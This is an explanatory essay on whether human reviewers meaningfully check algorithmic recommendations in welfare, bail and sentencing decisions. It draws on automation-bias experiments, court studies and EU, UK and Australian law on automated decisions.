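Hotline workers in Allegheny County saw wrong scores by accident, which let researchers check whether the workers noticed. Such accidents are rare, and ordinary case records seldom show whether a reviewer deferred to the tool or independently agreed with it. An experimenter can find out by controlling who sees the advice and making some of it wrong. Researchers can't do that with real defendants, so in courts they look for rules or chance events that led to different advice about similar defendants.

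### Advice that fits a stereotype

In a 2022 online experiment by Biermann and colleagues, described in a policy brief by Walter (2023), participants failed to identify or improve incorrect recommendations. An article in The Parliament Magazine similarly reported that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

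Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In their experiments in the Netherlands, participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Some participants thought the prediction came from an algorithm, and others thought it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert in the first experiment (605 people) or the second (904 people).

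The researchers therefore found no automation bias in the sense of special trust in machines, but people can still follow an algorithm's wrong predictions. If 40% of people follow a wrong prediction whether it comes from an algorithm or an expert, the comparison shows no automation bias, yet 40% of the decisions are wrong.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whoever had made the prediction. Researchers call this selective adherence. Reviewers who do this correct the tool more often for some people than for others. If a tool wrongly flags 100 claimants from the majority and 100 from a minority, and reviewers clear 50 of the first group and 30 of the second, their corrections create a gap of 20 wrongly flagged claimants between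 the groups.

A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspect had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

### Professionals advised by a biased tool

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

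About a third of the professionals chose without help. The others saw grades from one of two AI models: a "fair" one that did not use gender or nationality, and a "generic" one that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told them which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They still followed it as readily as those with the fair model followed theirs.

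The professionals followed neither model closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

The advice still changed the results. Professionals without AI favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one. Frequent disagreement therefore does not prove that reviewers are removing a tool's bias. If they disagree with its advice for unrelated reasons, some of the bias remains in their decisions.

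Correcting unfairness also differs from catching a mistake. The generic model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, so professionals could lose money by correcting its bias. Employees can face a similar conflict at work. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

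In a 2025 University of Washington experiment, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice. The researchers simulated this advice based on biases they had found in three language models. When the AI favoured a racial group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

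The design may explain much of the difference. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little reason to reject any single recommendation. The bias was visible only as a pattern across candidates, which a caseworker who opens one file at a time would struggle to see. Participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations showed 13% less bias, which suggests that what reviewers do before they see the advice can matter. Participants saw only recommendations, not drafted decisions with reasons.

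### How recommendations change judges' decisions

In real cases, some judges receive advice that changes abruptly at a cutoff. In the early 2000s, Virginia began providing risk scores for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for people who scored below a certain number. People just below and just above the cutoff are much alike but get different recommendations, so a jump in sentence severity there shows the recommendation's effect.

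Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people just below the cutoff for recommending an alternative sentence were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people just above it, because of the recommendation. Overall, judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative sentence.

Judges disagreed with the scores partly because they have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, while young people tend to get high risk scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 percentage points.

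Judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities did not measurably change statewide, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the tool.

Virginia gained little from the scores. Incarceration for nonviolent offences did not fall overall, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The journal version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports no detectable gains in public safety. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, which is the opposite of automation creep.

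Before June 2011, Kentucky judges setting bail could learn whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. That month, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the scoring stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. High-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, were the comparison group.

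The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to post money rose from 31% to 46%, an increase of about half. Part of the rise may have come from the law's other requirement, that judges consider the risk level, which they had previously done in only about 80% of cases. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cutoff.

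Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point out that she followed the recommendation. If this is right, teaching reviewers about automation bias will not stop all deference, because a reviewer who knows the tool may be wrong can still find it safer to agree. The effort of overriding the recommendation probably explains little of the judges' deference, since they only had to say a few words over the phone, such as "flight risk".

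In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) traces the racial gap in Kentucky's overrides mainly to differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation.

An agency can change its decisions by changing its tool's recommendations, even if everyone's formal powers stay the same. Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman, which found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's risk tool stopped recommending release. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who released someone. The tool's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the end of release recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

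### Whether overrides improve decisions

A judge who disagrees with a tool may be correcting an error or making one. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The law there lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, which gives researchers a clear measure of a good decision.

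The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look careless just for releasing more people. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested. The researchers then estimate how many would have done so if she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If the answer is 12, her overrides led to two more people missing court or being arrested, with no increase in the number released.

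The 80 defendants the tool would release include some the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used the outcomes of those judges' cases to estimate how detained defendants with similar scores would have behaved.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed appearances and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Since 83% of defendants were released, that is roughly 750 more such cases. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool would have done, while the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had overridden the tool at random.

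The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool at similar rates and in similar-looking cases, so override rates could not be used to tell them apart. They seem to have differed in how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial.

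It would be hard to let only the stronger judges override the tool, because even with about 600 cases each, the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably which ones are stronger. A benefits agency would have the same problem with its caseworkers, and few agencies assign cases at random.

Stevenson and Doleac warn that studies of judges' errors can mistake mercy for poor prediction. A judge who releases a 19-year-old with a high risk score may understand the risk and accept it, even in a bail hearing where the law does not allow that. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they separated defendants by age, race and seriousness of charge. Leniency towards one group is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though judges may have other reasons that the data do not capture.

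Judges' willingness to override the tool also depends on how much a mistake would hurt them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual practice, and the rate of missed appearances and new arrests hardly changed.

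This complicates the finding by Zerilli and colleagues that accountability seems to reduce automation bias. The effect probably depends on which mistakes people are blamed for. A judge who expects criticism only for releasing the wrong person has good reason to check a recommendation to release, but little reason to question a recommendation to detain.

### From the laboratory to the office

Laboratory participants usually decide a few simplified cases. They have no quota, and no manager asks why they disagreed with the tool. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made only 12 choices each, and some questioned the realism of the applicants' profiles and the format of the AI's advice. None of the experiments or court studies described here varied how many cases a person had to clear, so they cannot show how quickly review gets worse as reviewers have less time for each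 case.

Reviews in real offices could be better or worse than those in a laboratory. Quotas and fear of being questioned by a manager probably make caseworkers defer to the tool more. But an experienced caseworker can ring an employer, ask a colleague or recognise a problem from an earlier case, which participants looking at a fixed set of facts on a screen cannot do.

The bail judges are the most like hurried caseworkers. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. Yet they overrode the tool far more often than Poland's equally hurried counsellors, who had to justify each change in writing. The two jobs differ in many other ways, but short reviews can evidently lead to frequent overrides, most of which are no improvement, as well as to agreement with the tool.

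Giving reviewers better information may help more than encouraging them to disagree with the tool. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic predictions did not make radiologists more likely to decide correctly, on average, unless they also received contextual information. Zerilli and colleagues report that designs that force users to think before accepting an answer may reduce over-reliance, though users tend to like them less. They also report that, in simulated trials, warning judges that a risk tool was not very accurate seemed to help.

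These studies give little reason to expect reviewers to catch most of a tool's errors when they see only the facts the tool used. Reviewers have a better chance when they can find relevant facts the tool lacks and know how to weigh them. A caseworker who hadn't seen Nora's payslips would have no better basis for overriding the refusal than for accepting it.

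## When the law treats a recommendation as an automated decision

European data protection law gives people extra rights when a decision about them is "based solely on automated processing". Nora would have those rights if software alone refused her claim, but not if a caseworker weighed her payslips before refusing it. In her case, a caseworker approved the refusal without checking the €1,200, and an agency that calls its tool decision support will say that a person decided.

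### What the label saves an agency

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a social benefit. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and protects the people affected. A benefits agency will usually need such a law. It must also tell people that it automates the decision and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the decision uses health data, as Nora's does, further restrictions apply.

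An agency whose officials make the decisions avoids all of these duties, although it must still handle personal data lawfully, fairly and accurately. Adding an official to the end of the process is also much quicker than getting a law through parliament. So if two agencies use the same tool and review its output equally superficially, the one that admits to automation takes on more duties.

The label "recommendation" has no legal force by itself. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than a token review (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). But claimants see a signed letter and not how the official reviewed the file, so the label usually stands until a regulator investigates.

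Regulators can more easily prove that a decision was automated when no person was involved. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. It found that Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The board reported the fine in October 2026, and Uber has appealed. If Uber had paid staff to approve each deactivation, the authority would also have had to show that their approval was only a formality. Large fines for full automation may encourage other companies to hire staff for this purpose.

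### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She challenged the rejection in a Wiesbaden court, which referred the case to the EU's highest court.

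The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) held that the score could itself be the automated decision. The court reached this result in three steps:

1. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the word is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.
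3. The score significantly affected OQ, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The court did not examine what the bank's staff did with the score. If the score was the decision, the decision was made before anyone at the bank opened the file.

The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court added that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects.

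The ruling clearly matters to an agency that buys scores from a contractor. It is less certain how the ruling applies to an agency that scores its own claimants, as Rotterdam did, because that agency has the information and the gap is smaller. But the three steps do not depend on how many organisations are involved.

### Proving that officials rely on a score

The Court of Justice did not have to investigate how much banks relied on the score, because the Wiesbaden court had already determined that. Other claimants will have to establish the degree of reliance in their own cases, and the ruling sets no percentage as a threshold. A commentary on Mondaq raises the questions of what "draws strongly" means in practice and which features could identify it.

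A claimant has only her own refusal, which cannot show whether officials routinely follow the tool. The agency has the records, but it may not have to explain the tool's logic unless the decision was automated. In that case, she would need the information to prove that she is entitled to it. A regulator is better placed because it can demand logs, and the GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply.

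Even with the records, the overall override rate can mislead. Suppose a tool recommends refusing 200 claims and granting 800, and officials overturn 2 of the recommended refusals and 100 of the recommended grants. They depart from the tool in 10.2% of cases, which looks fairly independent, but they follow 99% of its recommendations to refuse. The finding in SCHUFA likewise concerned only what happened to people with low scores.

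A figure of 99% would not prove that the tool caused the refusals either, because the 198 people may have been plainly ineligible. The Court of Justice did not address this problem, perhaps because nobody disputed how much the score mattered.

### Explanations, and the plan to amend Article 22

A later Court of Justice ruling, in February 2025, made the right to an explanation more useful by requiring organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. The case concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency whose assessment had led a mobile phone company to turn down a customer. According to Rijo, an organisation that claims a trade secret must put that claim to the authority or court handling the case, rather than simply refuse to explain. The court also suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. Nora could then learn that she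 would have been under the limit if her two paydays had fallen in different months. But she is entitled to this explanation only if the decision to refuse her counts as automated.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would no longer frame Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change from its first draft compromise, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. Article 22 stays as it is in the meantime. The Commission's version kept the word "solely",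 so it would not have removed the incentive to call a tool advisory.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but later amended it. Since 5 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

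The Act also relaxed the prohibition, so organisations may now generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected about the decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO describing this as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The change should weaken the incentive to call a tool advisory, because organisations that admit to automating decisions now face fewer restrictions.

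The incentive remains strong for disability benefits because the Act still restricts automated decisions that use health data. Unless the claimant explicitly consents, the agency needs a contract or a law that requires or authorises the decision, and must also show a substantial public interest.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's local government innovation body, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also a duty that organisations have to carry out. An agency can be tempted to do only enough review to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions.

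The ICO's draft guidance treats a decision as automated unless a person can change the outcome and considers the relevant data in every case before the decision takes effect. Spot checks don't meet this test because some people would get no check. Entering data for a system that then decides doesn't meet it either, so the role Arkansas left its nurses would not count. The guidance also tells organisations to record how the person took part. A US court dealt with Idaho's similar formula under the constitutional right to fair procedures, so it did not have to define an automated decision.

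*Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's March 2026 report on recruitment, found that most employers the regulator engaged with regarded their tools as decision support. The evidence it saw indicated that in practice these employers were making solely automated decisions. In one case study, a manager was trained to review every candidate's score. She looked properly at the candidates the tool marked green but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as automated, even though the manager clicked to reject them and had access to all their answers.

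So one process can be automated for some people and not for others. In a benefits office, a caseworker might read every file the tool recommends granting but approve the refusals it recommends without reading the files. The agency could truthfully say that its staff review most claims, but every claim they didn't review would be a refusal.

The Act also lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular cases. They could require a minimum standard of review, or declare that a brief approval is enough. The Act already has a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if no person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if someone could have overridden it but never considered doing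 so.

The guidance is not yet final. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. The duty to prepare the code took effect on 12 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases.

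### The EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, by contrast, duties depend mainly on what a system is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping public authorities to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits. The duties therefore apply even if an official makes a genuine decision in every case.

Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell people when they use such a system on them, and anyone significantly affected by the resulting decision can ask what role the system played. The Act does not set a minimum review time per case or require anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors.

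Article 6(3) exempts systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk, including those that only perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment. The Act's introductory text gives examples such as indexing files, translating documents and linking data to other sources. The last example is worrying because linking claims to payroll records produced Nora's false €1,200. A summary of a hearing may also look preparatory, even if it leaves out the fact that would have changed the outcome.

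A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so a fraud score like Rotterdam's could not qualify for the exemption as preparatory work. For other tools, the developer assesses whether the exemption applies, based on the intended use, and must document that assessment. An agency that changes the intended use so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties. But automation creep often happens without such a change, as when a manager halves the time per case and officials stop opening the documents.

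The Act also does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people have written. That probably excludes the addition and income limit in Nora's case, as well as Robodebt's averaging. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion, but the ICO's draft guidance for Britain says that a system may not be making a decision at all if it only applies a rule that a person set.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May the European Parliament and the Council agreed a new timetable, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. The new timetable moves the date for listed uses such as benefits to 2 December 2027. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

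### Who decides in Australia

Australian law has no general equivalent of Article 22. The courts have instead had to ask whether a computer-generated letter contains a decision at all.

In 2014 a tax officer entered some details into a computer, which produced a letter offering to settle a taxpayer named Pintarich's debt for a lump sum of about A$839,000 that appeared to include the interest. He paid, and the tax office then told him that he still owed interest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office, holding that a decision generally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. No officer had concluded that the tax office should waive the interest, so the letter did not bind the office. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision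 had to adapt to automation.

Parliament can avoid this problem by stating whose decision it is. Social security law lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. Such a provision establishes who is responsible, but it does not make the decision correct or replace a judgment that the law requires a person to make. The automatic cancellations of jobseekers' payments were unlawful because nobody had considered whether to cancel them.

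If a caseworker clicks "approve", a court would probably find that she made a decision, however briefly she thought about it. The claimant could still argue that she had discretion and failed to exercise it, because she applied a rule without regard to the merits of the case or did what someone else told her. This argument requires evidence of what she considered.

The government accepted the Robodebt royal commission's call for a consistent legal framework, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. In October 2026 the Ombudsman was still recommending a separate law to let aged care officials depart from their algorithm, which suggests that much continues to depend on each programme's statute.

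A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. It requires organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies certain uses of personal information in computer programs. The duty covers programs that make decisions significantly affecting people and programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making such decisions, so an agency cannot avoid it just by calling a tool advisory. But a privacy policy describes types of decisions, so Nora would not learn from it that software had produced her €1,200 figure. The duty also gives her no right to an explanation or a human review.

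### One tool under four sets of rules

Suppose an agency uses a machine learning tool that profiles claimants from their medical and earnings records and recommends whether to grant a disability benefit. The agency's reviewer accepts 995 of every 1,000 recommendations and rarely looks at the evidence.

| Rules | Do they cover the tool? | What the agency would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably, because the review is a token one; the score may also count as the decision | Have a law that authorises the automation and protects claimants; explain the logic; meet the conditions for health data |
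| UK GDPR | Yes, for each claim without meaningful involvement | Meet the conditions for health data; let claimants comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, however often the reviewer disagrees | Give the reviewer training, authority and support; tell claimants about the tool |
| Australian law | The privacy duty applies; the decision's validity depends on the benefit statute | Describe this use in its privacy policy; make sure officials exercise any discretion the statute gives them |

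In Europe and Britain, the agency could avoid the automated-decision rules by making the review genuine. The low override rate alone would not show whether it was. In 2019 the UK regulator warned about reviewers who both routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

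Suppose a second reviewer opens all the evidence, understands the tool and still agrees 995 times, because the tool is very good. Under the British test she is meaningfully involved, and the decisions are hers. Under the SCHUFA ruling the answer is less clear, because a recommendation to refuse still almost always leads to a refusal. A court that looked only at that rate could treat her decisions as automated.

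## Making review effective or declaring the decision automated

An agency whose officials merely approve a tool's output can turn that approval into a real review or admit that the tool decides. Ben Green doubts that the first option usually works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise officials' discretion and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches fail for the same two reasons.

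### Green's two objections and his proposal

Policies that require human review give people a task they are bad at. An agency adopts a tool because it expects the tool to predict better than its staff, then asks the same staff to spot the tool's bad predictions, which is harder than making their own predictions. People often reject good advice and accept bad advice, and neither training nor explanations of the output have reliably fixed this.

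The official's presence also makes a poor tool look safe. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and said the technology had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the police should never have used the system, however careful the detectives were.

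He proposes that agencies justify high-stakes tools in writing before using them. If a decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the tool can make the decision largely or entirely alone. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In all other cases people decide by default, and the agency may add the tool only if tests show that it improves their decisions. The agency would test its planned form of oversight on laypeople and then on its own officials. The public or an elected body would have to approve the result, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology.

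Approval would achieve little without the tests. Arkansas could bring back an algorithm for home care once it gave proper notice, even if the new one measured need inaccurately.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who absorbs the blame when a system they barely control fails, which protects the system. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. Another reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. Newspapers blamed human error, although plant managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

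Nora's caseworker is in a similar position. The refusal names him but not the manager who set his quota or the analyst who wrote the earnings rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a test from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven of whether an outcome can be traced to someone who understood the system and could influence it. The caseworker fails this test if he did not know how the software added up earnings.

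The person closest to an automated decision does not always get the blame. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarises research on car crashes which found that people blamed drivers even when automation limited what the drivers could do, but blamed them less as automation increased. In Robodebt, the corruption findings were against senior officials, perhaps partly because the scheme had removed the officers who would otherwise have signed off on the debts.

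### When reviewers do correct errors

Some evidence suggests that reviewers can catch a tool's errors. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's hotline workers noticed many scores that were too low, though he also cites research in which wrong algorithmic advice made experts' judgments worse. In HMRC's pilot, staff who checked payroll records cleared some people before they lost any money. In both cases the reviewers had a source of information that the tool had not used. A payslip can show what Nora earned, but much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that no document in the file can settle, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again.

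Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that oversight can work if organisations design it deliberately and assign trained people to specific roles. They count developers who monitor a tool over many cases and retrain it, and compliance officers who enforce the rules, as part of oversight. Green reserves "human oversight" for judgment about a specific output, so the disagreement is partly about what the term means. But better reviewers would not resolve his other objection, that effective review of an unjust tool makes it harder to argue for abolishing it.

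### Measures that could make review work

The EDPS says that officials need information, time, the power to override a tool, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the decision to be fair. It adds that organisations must create these conditions rather than leave them to individual officials.

An agency can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by putting invented claims with known errors in the queue, recording who catches them and telling the reviewer afterwards. This may also keep reviewers alert when real mistakes are rare. Airports do something similar by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains.

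In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in only a tenth of displays. They missed fewer Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained one and gave feedback on them. But when there were two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often the extra displays included each one. Planting claims with four-weekly pay might therefore help caseworkers spot Nora's problem without helping them notice a misread medical report. Planted errors should also vary in size. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos detected 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

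An agency can reduce deference by making officials record a judgment before they see the output. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge three criminal cases, and a supposed AI system gave the wrong answer in one of them. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. But once the first group saw the wrong answer too, only 43% of them gave the right final verdict, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group. Few people adopted the AI's answer outright, but about 45% moved to a "medium" probability of guilt.

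The first judgment is therefore most useful if the agency keeps it and sends disagreements to a second official who has seen neither answer. This takes time, and judging first does not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three designs meant to make people think before accepting AI advice failed to reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about violence risk.

Officials also need practice without the tool, or they may lose the skill to check it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Changes in patients or effort may explain some of the fall. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and a benefits agency could similarly require caseworkers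 to decide some claims unaided each month.

A minimum review time is meant to stop reviewers from skipping the reading to meet quotas. Software could refuse to accept a decision in the first ten minutes, but the reviewer might just wait. Becker and colleagues report earlier research in which a forced delay did not stop people from missing rare targets. A cap on cases per day, based on how long officials take to read full files, would at least remove the reason to hurry. It is uncertain how many more errors reviewers would then catch, because the experiments on reviewers did not vary their caseloads.

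If accepting and overriding take equal effort, officials have less reason to agree just to save time. Poland's counsellors had to justify every change in writing and rarely made one, which suggests that effort matters, though they had other reasons to leave profiles unchanged. Agencies should not reward overrides for their own sake. In an experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), one group became less willing to follow advice they knew to be 85% accurate. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points because the answers they substituted were right only about a quarter of the time.

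Another safeguard is to take no action against a person until an official has verified the tool's output. This protects people even if officials review badly. The tool may open an enquiry, but payments continue until an official has checked independent evidence and the claimant has had time to reply. The case for this rests more on what happened at HMRC than on experiments. Many of the eligible people whose payments stopped would probably have kept them if HMRC had asked first. Checking a sample of decisions afterwards is no substitute because, as the EDPS points out, the harm may already have happened. The main objection is that money lost to organised fraud can disappear within days. In those cases, an agency could allow a short hold that ends automatically unless an official finds evidence of fraud.

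A rule requiring fresh approval for workflow changes is meant to prevent automation creep. The original approval would list the checks, the time per case and the point at which officials see the output, and anyone who wanted to weaken one of these would have to go back to whoever approved the tool. The list should also cover how the agency selects cases for review, since *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. HMRC's rollout shows the need for this rule, because the board that approved it did not know about the missing payroll check. The agency should still be free to restore a safeguard immediately and seek approval later.

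Published override and appeal figures let outsiders see problems that managers have missed or ignored. According to the EDPS, an outside audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a tool that assesses domestic violence risk, in 95% of cases. Such information is scarce. *Automating public services* (Dent, 2024) reports that only one of 55 British systems on a register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, is considered highly transparent. Publishing the number of refusals overturned on appeal would hardly help fraudsters, which is the objection public bodies often raise to disclosure. An agency should publish the override rate alongside the error rate from a random sample, or managers may treat the override rate as a target.

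### Admitting that software decides

If an agency can't provide a real review, it can declare the decision automated. It would publish the rule and the results of testing it on old claims. It would notify each person that software had made the decision, and list the figures used and their sources. An appeal would go to an official who could replace the decision, and existing payments would continue during the appeal. If the appeal exposed a faulty rule, the agency would correct it for everyone affected.

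Suppose Nora's agency had published its rule that it adds up all wages paid in a calendar month. An advice worker could have pointed out the problem with four-weekly pay before the first refusal. Nora's notice would have shown that the €1,200 was two payments of €600, and she could have replied with her payslips.

People who share Green's worry about false reassurance can see declaring a decision automated as more honest than having an official sign off without thinking. It makes the agency's leaders responsible for the rule, and claimants know what to challenge. The argument is strongest when the decision requires little judgment. Green suggests that too much human involvement can make such decisions worse.

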